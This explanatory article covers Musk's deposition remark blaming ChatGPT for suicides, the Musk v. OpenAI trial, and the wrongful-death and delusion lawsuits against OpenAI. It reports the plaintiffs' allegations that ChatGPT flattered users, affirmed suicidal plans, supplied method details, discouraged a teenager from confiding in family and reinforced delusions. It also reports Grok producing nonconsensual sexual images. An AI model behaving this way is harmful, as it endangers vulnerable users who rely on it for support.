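# Musk's Remark on ChatGPT and Suicide, the Responses to It, and Its Place in the Musk v. OpenAI Trial

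## The lawsuit, the deposition and what Musk said

*Musk v. OpenAI* (*Musk v. Altman* on the court's docket) is a civil case that Elon Musk brought in 2024 against OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of his company SpaceX since February 2026. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business. In sworn testimony before the trial, he also said that nobody had committed suicide because of Grok, but that apparently people had because of ChatGPT. The transcript became public in late February 2026, two months before a jury in Oakland, California, began to hear the case.

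### From charity to business

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the case, set out the largely undisputed history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that the technology should benefit the public. Musk and Altman became co-chairs, and Musk was one of the largest donors.

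By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. That September Musk emailed the others, telling them either to leave or to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and then moved its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the subsidiary in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion.

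Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed again in federal court on 5 August. That November he added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping the other defendants break their obligations. OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims in the federal suit in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) summarised Musk's complaint as alleging that Altman and Brockman exploited his altruism to lure him into funding the venture while only pretending to share his concerns. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) quoted a post on X, which Musk owns, in which he said the two men "stole a charity".

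Fortune (2026) reported that, just before the trial, Musk was seeking as much as $134 billion, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm rather than to himself. He also wanted orders returning OpenAI to nonprofit status and removing Altman and Brockman from their posts.

OpenAI gives a very different account of the same years. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), it says that Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure would come next, and that the talks failed because the others refused him full control. Both sides quote Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk's lawyers treated this as close to a confession. OpenAI replies that Brockman was considering Musk's demand that he commit to the nonprofit, and never accepted it because he thought it would be deceptive to accept and then change course. OpenAI also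 described the suit as part of a harassment campaign meant to slow it down and help xAI. That accusation matters for the remark about suicide because Musk was comparing a product he sells with the product of the company he was suing.

### What the court had to decide

Musk's central claim at trial was breach of charitable trust. Someone who gives money to a charity for its general work ordinarily cannot dictate how the charity spends it. But a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, which the charity breaches if it uses the money for something else. As an example, Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, while a gift to the hospital generally does not, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. Musk therefore had to show that his donations came with specific terms.

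It was unclear whether safety was one of those terms. In the pre-trial papers, Musk relied on his own testimony that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source (publishing its technology for anyone to use) and that it stay a nonprofit. By the trial, his side said the gifts were for the safe, open-source development of AI. Even under that broader description, the alleged breach concerned OpenAI's structure and its dealings with Microsoft and insiders. None of the claims required a finding about whether ChatGPT had harmed its users.

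Musk also had to have sued within the *statute of limitations*, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. For breach of charitable trust, the judge set it at three years from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Musk sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024, so he would be too late if he knew or should have known before 5 August 2021. He answered that the deals of 2019 and 2021 had not alarmed him and that the Microsoft deal of 2023 revealed the breach. The jury eventually decided the case on whether he had sued in time.

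That jury was advisory. Its nine members would answer the questions on the verdict form, and Gonzalez Rogers did not have to adopt their answers, but she had said she probably would. Such juries are unusual. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court reviewing the case (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

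### The deposition

A *deposition* is questioning under oath and on the record before trial, usually in a lawyer's office without a judge present. The other side's lawyers ask a plaintiff most of the questions, to learn what the plaintiff will say and commit them to that account. The questions can range widely because the test for relevance is looser than at trial. Jurors hear a passage from the transcript only if one of the parties introduces it in court and the judge allows it.

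Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*, a news aggregator's summary, dates Musk's video deposition to September 2025. The court file fits that date, since OpenAI cited his testimony in its motion of 17 October. Much of his testimony is redacted in the public copy of that motion, which helps explain why the remark drew attention only five months after he made it.

The parts of the deposition that mattered to the lawyers concerned dates and money. Musk testified that in 2017 he, in the judge's words, "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and that he came to think his co-founders really wanted a closed, profit-maximising company. OpenAI argued that if he suspected a swindle in 2017, he could not wait until 2024 to sue. Musk's side pointed to his testimony that he had kept funding OpenAI once he understood that its nonprofit, open-source mission would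 continue, and to payments that ran until September 2020. Judge Gonzalez Rogers concluded in January 2026 that suspicion was not the same as knowledge and that a jury should hear the dispute. Her order draws on the deposition repeatedly but never mentions Grok or suicide.

### The pause letter and the remark

The exchange about suicide grew out of questions about an open letter that Musk had signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the letter in March 2023. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and its stated reason was safety. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model, so OpenAI had the most to lose from a pause. Musk was among the letter's best-known signatories.

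Musk was also setting up xAI at about that time, and the company was incorporated within weeks of the letter. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that he had asked the leader in the field to pause while he prepared to compete with it. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, returned to the point in court the following spring and asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to The Verge's courtroom notes as copied in techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. His reply played down the letter's importance but did not explain why he had not disclosed his plans. The timing does not prove a commercial motive, though, since someone who sincerely thought OpenAI careless might want both a pause and a rival laboratory.

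Musk brought up the two companies' safety records during the deposition's questions about this letter. Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026) quotes him as saying "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", followed by "apparently they have because of ChatGPT". He was responding to a questioner's suggestion that his concern for safety served his business, and his comparison presented that business as the safer one.

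### What the words claim

"Because of" means that the chatbot brought about deaths that would otherwise not have happened, or at least contributed substantially to them. That is a stronger claim than saying that people who died had used ChatGPT, that they had talked to it about suicide, or that some of its replies were dangerous. Relatives who had begun to bring wrongful-death suits against OpenAI were alleging this, but no court had ruled that they were right. Press accounts tended to soften the remark. Bizz Buzz wrote in its summary that ChatGPT "has been linked to suicides", and Particle.news used "tied to" in its headline. A link is much easier to establish than a cause, so these paraphrases were more defensible than the claim Musk made.

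However, by saying "apparently" Musk signalled that he was passing on what he had heard or read, and he claimed no inside knowledge of any death. That hedge is fair in conversation but weakens the sentence as evidence, because the federal rules generally confine an ordinary witness at trial to matters within the witness's own knowledge. If either side had tried to use the sentence to prove that ChatGPT killed someone, the other could easily have objected on that ground. The sentence can show little more than what Musk believed in September 2025, or what he wanted his questioners to think he believed.

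Musk did not hedge the half of his remark about Grok, although it is the harder half to know. Confirming that "nobody" fits the claim would require knowing the circumstances of every suicide among Grok's users. Musk controls the company that holds Grok's records, so he was better placed than most people to look, but conversation logs do not generally show which users later died. Particle.news reports him as saying that no such *cases* involve Grok, a narrower claim that a search of court records could test. The absence of a lawsuit is only weak evidence that there has been no death, because families may not know what a relative typed into a chatbot, and those who do know may not sue.

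Even if both halves of Musk's remark were true, they would be weak evidence of which chatbot is safer. ChatGPT came out a year before Grok and has had many times as many users. If the two were equally dangerous per user and Grok had a twentieth as many users, one would expect one death connected with Grok for every twenty connected with ChatGPT. With numbers that small, zero would not be surprising. To support his conclusion, Musk would have needed to compare deaths per user, but he compared only whether there had been any.

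### The rest of the safety testimony

Musk's remark was part of a broader complaint in the deposition that OpenAI's commercial partnerships compromised safety. The reasoning is that a nonprofit with no investors can hold back a product it has doubts about, whereas a company that owes its backers a return will feel pressure to release it. This was the strongest connection between safety and the lawsuit, because it made safety a reason to care about OpenAI's legal form. The same reasoning would apply to Musk's own company, xAI, which has investors and sells the chatbot Grok.

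Musk also spoke about the risks of AGI and about Google and its co-founder Larry Page. He has said for years that Page did not take the dangers of AI seriously and that OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google. The founders' early wish for "someone other than Google" supports the second claim. In his testimony, Musk used the word "safety" for two different kinds of harm. One is the future danger of very capable systems controlled by a single company. The other is suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, which involves one user at a time and is already before the courts.

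Musk had said publicly that he gave OpenAI about $100 million, but in the deposition he acknowledged that the figure was about $44.8 million. Gonzalez Rogers put his donations at approximately $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. According to OpenAI, its tax filings show about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. A gift of $100 million would have been three-quarters of that total, and $38 million is a little over a quarter.

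## The deaths behind the remark and OpenAI's first answers, August 2025 to January 2026

When Musk testified in September 2025, one lawsuit blamed ChatGPT for a suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI on 26 August over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Musk named no case in the remarks the press later quoted, but this was the obvious one. The New York Times covered the suit the day it was filed, and Matthew Raine testified about his son before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September. By the time the transcript of Musk's testimony came out, relatives had sued over at least four more suicides.

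### The Raine lawsuit

The Raines filed suit in the California Superior Court in San Francisco against three OpenAI entities, Altman personally, and unnamed employees and investors. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes how Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about anxiety and then suicide. The Raines allege that it gave him detailed information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger, and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he was close only to the chatbot and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Adam died on 11 April 2025.

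The parents argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Two of their seven claims are for *strict product liability*, which requires them to prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. Two more allege negligence. In the wrongful-death claim, the parents seek compensation for their own loss, and in a *survival action* they pursue claims that Adam could have brought himself. In the last claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, they ask the court to order changes to the product. *For All Issues So Triable*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, lists mandatory age verification among these changes and compares such orders to public policy.

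The parents blame design features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which OpenAI released in May 2024. These include a memory of personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, and *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents also allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on such conversations in the months before Adam died. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* summarises this as a move from refusing to continue towards comforting and engaging the user. If the parents can prove it, this allegation is more damaging than the original ones, because OpenAI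 would have chosen to weaken a safeguard it already had.

Parts of the complaint resemble Musk's case. The Raines accuse OpenAI's nonprofit parent of betraying its "core safety mission", and they say the company rushed out GPT-4o to compete with Google while its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. Musk made a similar argument about commercial pressure and safety in the deposition. But the Raines want damages and safeguards, and their product-liability claims would apply equally to a company that had never been a charity.

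### Seven more suits in November

On 6 November 2025 two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California state courts. Four concerned suicides. In the other three, living plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. The table gives the main allegations as the plaintiffs' lawyers described them in their announcement (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025).

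| Person | Plaintiff | Court | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas (died) | His parents | Los Angeles | ChatGPT's messages became affectionate, and in a four-hour conversation before his death it affirmed his intentions instead of urging him to get help |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17, Georgia (died) | Cedric Lacey | San Francisco | ChatGPT acted as a confidant and, after some hesitation, answered questions about methods |
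| Joshua Enneking, 26, Florida (died) | Karen Enneking | San Francisco | He described an imminent plan, expecting ChatGPT to alert a human reviewer, and nobody came |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48, Oregon (died) | His wife, Kate Fox | Los Angeles | ChatGPT answered as if it were a sentient being and reinforced delusions that cut him off from other people |
| Jacob Irwin, 30, Wisconsin | Himself | San Francisco | ChatGPT praised his speculative physics as a breakthrough, and he later needed hospital care for mania and psychosis |
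| Hannah Madden, 32, North Carolina | Herself | Los Angeles | ChatGPT posed as divine beings and encouraged her to leave her job and take on debt |
| Allan Brooks, 48, Ontario | Himself | Los Angeles | ChatGPT assured him more than 50 times that an imaginary mathematical discovery was real |

All seven plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Their lawyers allege that the company cut safety testing from months to one week to get ahead of Google's Gemini. The suits combine product-liability, negligence and consumer-protection claims with allegations of assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The last two are usually criminal charges, but these are civil cases, and no prosecutor had charged OpenAI. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025), an Associated Press report, says the company called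 the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

At least three of the four people had already died when Musk testified, but their families had not yet sued. *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides* (2025), a post on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists Raine as the only earlier suicide case against the company. Musk therefore cannot have meant the November cases unless he had private information. Those cases made his sentence look better supported in February than it had been in September.

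The cases also differ in how directly they connect the chatbot with a death. Shamblin and Lacey were exchanging messages with ChatGPT within hours of dying. The connection is much less direct in Ceccanti's case. By his wife's account, he stopped using ChatGPT, suffered a breakdown, went back to it, and then stopped again with a friend's help. A behavioural health centre later assessed him and released him within hours, and he died afterwards. A jury could still find that ChatGPT had started the decline, but it would have to consider several other possible causes. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law-journal site, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims in cases like these will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts. A win for one family would therefore not establish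 that ChatGPT had caused the other deaths.

In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. The news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported "at least eight" wrongful-death suits as of January. That figure may be unreliable, because the August and November filings also total eight suits but cover only five deaths.

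None of these cases had gone to trial by late February 2026. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 27 February 2026) reported that a California court had joined a number of them into a single coordinated proceeding but had not yet assigned a judge. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file more cases.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said that a full reading of his chats showed the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal (2025), a trade publication for the insurance industry. The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and had written that people he trusted ignored him when he reached out to them. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people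 more than 100 times.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant because his parents have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a death that might have happened anyway. They don't settle the matter, since a chatbot's replies may most affect people who are already at risk. The evidence also hurts OpenAI's defense, because the company knows about Adam's history from what he typed into ChatGPT, and his parents allege, in part, that OpenAI's systems registered his decline and never intervened.

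The count of 100 referrals is partly consistent with the parents' complaint, which acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" but alleges that it then carried on with the conversation. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a referral is enough when the chatbot goes on to supply what it should have withheld. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children's use of technology, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that mentioning a hotline while continuing to talk "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement" (Tuquero, 2025).

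OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which forbid people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It argued that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", a passage a columnist in The Independent quoted with disgust. Defendants often list every available defence at this stage to avoid losing any, which explains some of the wording. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest part to defend, because OpenAI had evidently foreseen that people at risk of self-harm would use ChatGPT. Tuquero notes that, by the company's own account, it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who show signs of wanting to hurt themselves towards help. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot "in the very way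 it was programmed to act".

The company took a gentler tone in public. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, offered the family sympathy and explained that, as a defendant, the company had to respond to specific allegations. It said that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats and that OpenAI had given the court the transcripts under seal. Sealing them protected Adam's privacy but also prevented outsiders from checking what the full transcripts showed. On 17 December OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to publish.

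### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI began announcing changes on the day the Raines sued, with a blog post on safeguards it hoped to improve. It has acknowledged that some of ChatGPT's safeguards weaken over long conversations, which is what most of the families describe. A week after the post, it set out a plan for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would pass some conversations showing acute distress to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering and, according to OpenAI, apply safety guidelines more consistently.

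OpenAI added parental controls at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set the hours of use, turn off the memory of past chats, and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of possible harm. OpenAI also began to introduce software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Tuquero that this was overdue, because others had shown by 2023 that such systems could work. The company did less for adults in danger. It may contact the police about users who threaten other people but, citing privacy, does not report users who threaten only themselves. The Enneking suit concerns this policy, since Joshua Enneking allegedly believed that someone would come to him if he described his plan.

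OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, reported results for an updated version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, experts counted 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model scored 91% for compliance with OpenAI's rules, compared with 77% for the GPT-5 version released in August.

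OpenAI ran these tests itself, using its own definition of a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, scoring errors are unlikely to explain an improvement of that size. It also implies that GPT-4o, the model the families blame, had a good deal of room to improve. The families may not be able to use that much at trial, because American courts generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence.

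### What the October estimate measures

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", a figure reporters went on to quote widely. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Tuquero multiplied the two figures to get 1.2 million people a week.

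OpenAI estimated the percentage by searching conversations for signs of suicidal intent. The figure therefore doesn't distinguish people whom ChatGPT helped from people whom it made worse. It also doesn't show how many were already suicidal before they used ChatGPT, how many would have been suicidal without it, or how many went on to harm themselves. To estimate harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, or follow users over time, and OpenAI did neither for this estimate.

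The 0.15% figure is also an uncertain measure of distress. When a condition is rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms, a point OpenAI itself makes with the example of a medical test. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so the rates here are invented for illustration. Suppose that one user in 1,000 expresses suicidal intent, and that the detector catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.09% of all users correctly and about 0.06% by mistake, for the published total of 0.15%. Two in every five flags would be false. The detector will also miss people who hide their intent.

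The rate at which ChatGPT answers these users badly would be more useful for judging the product. OpenAI said that its recent changes had cut the rate of non-compliant answers in real use by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the rate before or after, so readers could not tell how many bad answers remained.

Musk could not have had the estimate in mind in September, because OpenAI published it a month later. It also would not have supported him, because it does not include deaths. It is relevant to the lawsuits, however, because a company that has estimated that a large number of its users talk about suicide every week can hardly argue that it did not expect such use.

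### The exchange of 20 January 2026

Musk took up the subject publicly in January, before his testimony was released. He first responded on X to a report of a murder-suicide by a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT heavily. Complex quotes him as calling it "diabolical" and writing that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide". On 20 January, he shared a post by DogeDesigner, whom Stocktwits' *Sam Altman Points Fingers At Tesla Autopilot, Grok Issues* describes as a cryptocurrency-focused influencer, and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT."

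DriveSpark's *Sam Altman Raises Questions Over Tesla Autopilot After Elon Musk Blames ChatGPT* (2026) quotes DogeDesigner's post as saying that ChatGPT "has now been linked to 9 deaths", and that in five cases its interactions "are alleged to have led to death by suicide". The Raine and November suits also involve five suicides. The post was fairly careful about what had been proved, but NDTV, an Indian news broadcaster, reported it as alleging that the chatbot had caused all nine deaths. Musk went further than either in his comment about the murder-suicide, where he used the word "convinced" and so stated as fact what a court would have to decide. In his deposition he had qualified his claim with "apparently".

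Altman replied within hours. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) described each man as raising deaths linked to the other's products, but the first half of Altman's reply was about ChatGPT. He said Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now complained that it was too relaxed. Almost a billion people used it, he said, and some of them might be "in very fragile mental states". OpenAI felt a "huge responsibility" and would do its best, but these were "tragic and complicated" situations that deserved respect. He said it was hard to protect vulnerable users while keeping the product useful to everyone else.

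He then wrote that apparently more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's car company, Tesla. He said he had ridden in a car using it only once, some time before, and had thought it "far from a safe thing" for Tesla to have released. He added that he would not even start on some of the decisions about Grok, and accused Musk of taking the saying "every accusation is a confession" very far.

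The passage about fragile users comes closest to answering the charge. With that many users, some will die by suicide whether or not the product harms anyone, so a list of users who died cannot by itself prove that ChatGPT is dangerous. But this does not address the families' evidence, which consists of specific replies ChatGPT gave to the people who died. Altman did not deny that those replies had contributed to the deaths, even though his company had denied it in court two months earlier in the Raine case. As a defendant, he had good reason to be vague, because anything he wrote could have come up in the lawsuits.

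Altman's point about restrictions is also only a partial answer. Stricter safeguards do interrupt people who are not in danger, and OpenAI had been adjusting the balance. In October Altman had announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions in most cases. The trade-off explains why some mistakes are likely, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI made too many. The charge that Musk was inconsistent is weaker still, since someone can think a chatbot is too cautious about politics, for example, and too willing to go along with delusions.

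Altman's Autopilot comparison does not answer the charge. If Tesla released an unsafe system, that affects Musk's standing to criticise others, but not whether ChatGPT is safe. The comparison also has the same weaknesses as Musk's remark. Altman gave no source for the figure of 50, hedged it with "apparently" as Musk had done under oath, and did not compare it with the distance driven with Autopilot or the number of deaths expected without it. A crash "related to" Autopilot may be one in which the system was on but the driver was at fault. Tesla denies the allegations about its driver-assistance systems, according to DriveSpark.

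Tesla faced several wrongful-death suits over Autopilot, and a jury in one of them had already awarded $329 million in damages, according to MEXC. That made Altman's example stronger in one respect, because the families suing OpenAI had no verdict. His line about Grok concerned a different sort of harm. Stocktwits connects it to a dispute over the chatbot's images that regulators were examining. The line challenged the idea that Musk's own chatbot was the safe alternative, but Altman offered no evidence that anyone had died because of Grok.

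## How OpenAI, the press and commentators responded in February and March 2026

TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported Musk's remark on 27 February 2026, and other outlets had repeated it by the next day. Several seem to have rewritten the same account. Bizz Buzz and The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has ‘Cleaner Track Record’* both quote Musk as saying that signing the pause letter "seemed like a good idea", mention its 1,100 signatories, and then describe his "alarming" conversations with Larry Page. The Daily Perspective's *Musk's Safety Claims Against OpenAI Undercut by Grok's Own Record* (2026) credits TechCrunch by name. The number of articles therefore doesn't show that many journalists had read the transcript.

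Some outlets repeated the remark without comment. Others pointed out that the claims against ChatGPT were unproven, or that Grok had caused its own scandal in January by generating sexual images of real people. OpenAI does not seem to have responded to Musk's remark.

### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI, its lawyers and Altman do not appear to have replied publicly to the remark when the transcript came out. Bizz Buzz and The Hans India carry no comment from the company. On the day of TechCrunch's report, OpenAI published its update on mental-health work, but that post concerned the families' lawsuits.

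OpenAI usually responds to Musk by questioning his motives. A post-trial version of its web page about him attributes his behaviour to "jealousy, regret for walking away from OpenAI" and a wish to derail a competitor, and calls his lawsuits "baseless". On X in April, OpenAI accused Musk of trying to "pretend to change his tune" when he proposed that any damages go to its nonprofit, according to Indian Television Dot Com's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk’s lawsuit ahead of trial*. These statements bear on how far to trust Musk but can't show whether he was right about ChatGPT.

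OpenAI had good reasons to keep quiet. A new statement, like Altman's post in January, could have come up in the families' lawsuits, and it would have brought the remark more press coverage.

OpenAI was also trying to keep much of the safety debate out of the trial. Koenig (2026) reported in *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety* that Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft filed competing briefs on 25 February about what jurors should see. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Musk's expert on AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, arguing among other things that his opinions were irrelevant to the facts in dispute. That argument would have been awkward to make in court while OpenAI was debating ChatGPT's safety record in the press.

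Musk's position was even more awkward, because his lawyers were asking the judge to keep evidence about Grok from the jury in the same week that the public learned he had cited Grok's record under oath. MLex's *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial* (2026) reported that he was trying to stop OpenAI from introducing information about xAI's practices. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) records that the request also covered Grok, which he called irrelevant and unduly prejudicial. His testimony and the request are compatible, since a witness has to answer questions and lawyers routinely try to exclude evidence that might hurt their client. But a complete ban on evidence about Grok would have excluded his own comparison along with everything that undermined it.

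OpenAI could have answered by attacking Grok, as Altman had hinted he might in January, but that also carried a risk. If OpenAI argued that a developer is to blame for whatever its chatbot produces, the families suing OpenAI could use the same argument against it. During the trial, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft might be planning to raise Grok's behaviour later, or avoiding it because the law on chatbots was so unclear.

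### What the press did with the remark

The shortest reports were the least careful. Inshorts, an Indian app that condenses news into a few sentences, ran the headline *Grok caused no suicide, OpenAI's ChatGPT did*, followed by Musk's name (Mishra, 2026). The full quotation underneath included "apparently", the one word with which Musk qualified his accusation, but people who read only the headline would have missed it. The headline correctly attributed the accusation to Musk but overstated how firmly he had made it.

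Other outlets described the basis of the accusation. The Hans India wrote that Musk "alleged" it and explained that plaintiffs were arguing that emotionally intense or manipulative exchanges had contributed to severe distress. Particle.news said that the harm "remains unproven in court". This caveat was useful because no judge had found merit in the lawsuits, and a reader who knows only that they exist may assume that one had.

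Bizz Buzz made a subtler mistake in writing that Musk had suggested the deaths strengthened his legal case. Nothing it quoted from him supports this. He was defending his reasons for signing a letter, saying "I just wanted AI safety to be prioritised" and denying that competition had anything to do with it. None of his legal claims required proof that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, so the article needed to explain how the deaths would help him win, but it did not.

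The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, also recorded the remark in its monitor, which uses AI to sort news stories about harm from AI. OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026) classifies the story as an "AI incident", meaning harm that has already happened rather than a hazard that might cause it. The explanation, which the page marks as AI-generated and not the OECD's official view, is that the involvement of lawsuits and investigations "confirms that these harms have materialized". This is mistaken, because a lawsuit shows only that somebody alleges harm, and an investigation shows that an official thinks the matter worth looking into. The deaths were real, but the families still had to prove that ChatGPT caused them. Anyone using such entries to count incidents would also need to check that a new story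 about old deaths had not added to the total.

The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed, made the fullest argument against Musk, in an article credited to an "AI editorial persona" rather than a human columnist. The article argues that a developer's own assessment of its safety cannot replace an independent audit, especially when the developer makes it during a lawsuit. It also says that a good record on one kind of harm does not carry over to another, and warns against confusing "the absence of documented harm with the presence of genuine safety".

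That last point is the strongest, because it applies even if Musk was right that nobody had died because of Grok. The article is less convincing when it treats the image scandal in January as contradicting his September testimony, which was about suicides.

### Errors about when and where he spoke

Some outlets got basic facts wrong. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* said that Musk had "urged the court" to consider ChatGPT's safety record. He had made the remark months earlier while answering an opposing lawyer's questions, with no courtroom or jury involved. The error made an aside under questioning sound like a planned part of his case. The Hans India put "Cleaner Track Record" in quotation marks in its headline, but its article never quotes Musk saying those words.

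Beeble's *Musk Escalates OpenAI Legal Battle* (2026), which carries the byline "Beeble AI Agent", misdated Musk's deposition to February 2026, when the transcript became public. The error matters for judging what he knew, because only one of the five suicide cases, the Raines', existed when he testified. The wrong date also makes it seem that he praised Grok's record a month after the image scandal, which would have been far more brazen.

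BitcoinWorld's *Explosive* (2026) made the opposite mistake and put the deposition in September 2024, when Adam Raine was alive and had only just begun to use ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork. It says plaintiffs filed three lawsuits against OpenAI between June and August 2024, a year before the Raines brought the first known suicide case. It also dates the image scandal to September 2024 and the trial to November 2024, though the trial had not begun when the article appeared on 28 February 2026. It quotes Musk complaining about "quarterly earnings calls", but the quotation is absent from Bizz Buzz and The Hans India and would be an odd complaint about OpenAI, which had no public shareholders. Given these errors, none of the article's unsupported details is credible.

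Bizz Buzz and The Hans India were more careful but got the trial date wrong. Both said the trial was expected the following month, meaning March, although Koenig had already reported on 26 February that it would begin in late April.

### Grok's image scandal

The most common objection to Musk's remark was that Grok had a bad record of its own. In January 2026, nude images of real people that Grok had generated without their consent flooded X, and some allegedly showed minors. On 22 January, two days after Musk told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT, The New York Times (2026) reported new estimates that Grok had put millions of sexualised images on the platform within days.

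Ashley St. Clair, a conservative political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, had already sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. In *Defective by Design?*, an article on a law school's entertainment-law site, Baldocchi describes her as one of the prominent recent victims of nonconsensual *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or audio of a person). The title's question could also be asked about ChatGPT, since the Raines also argue that a chatbot's design made it a defective product.

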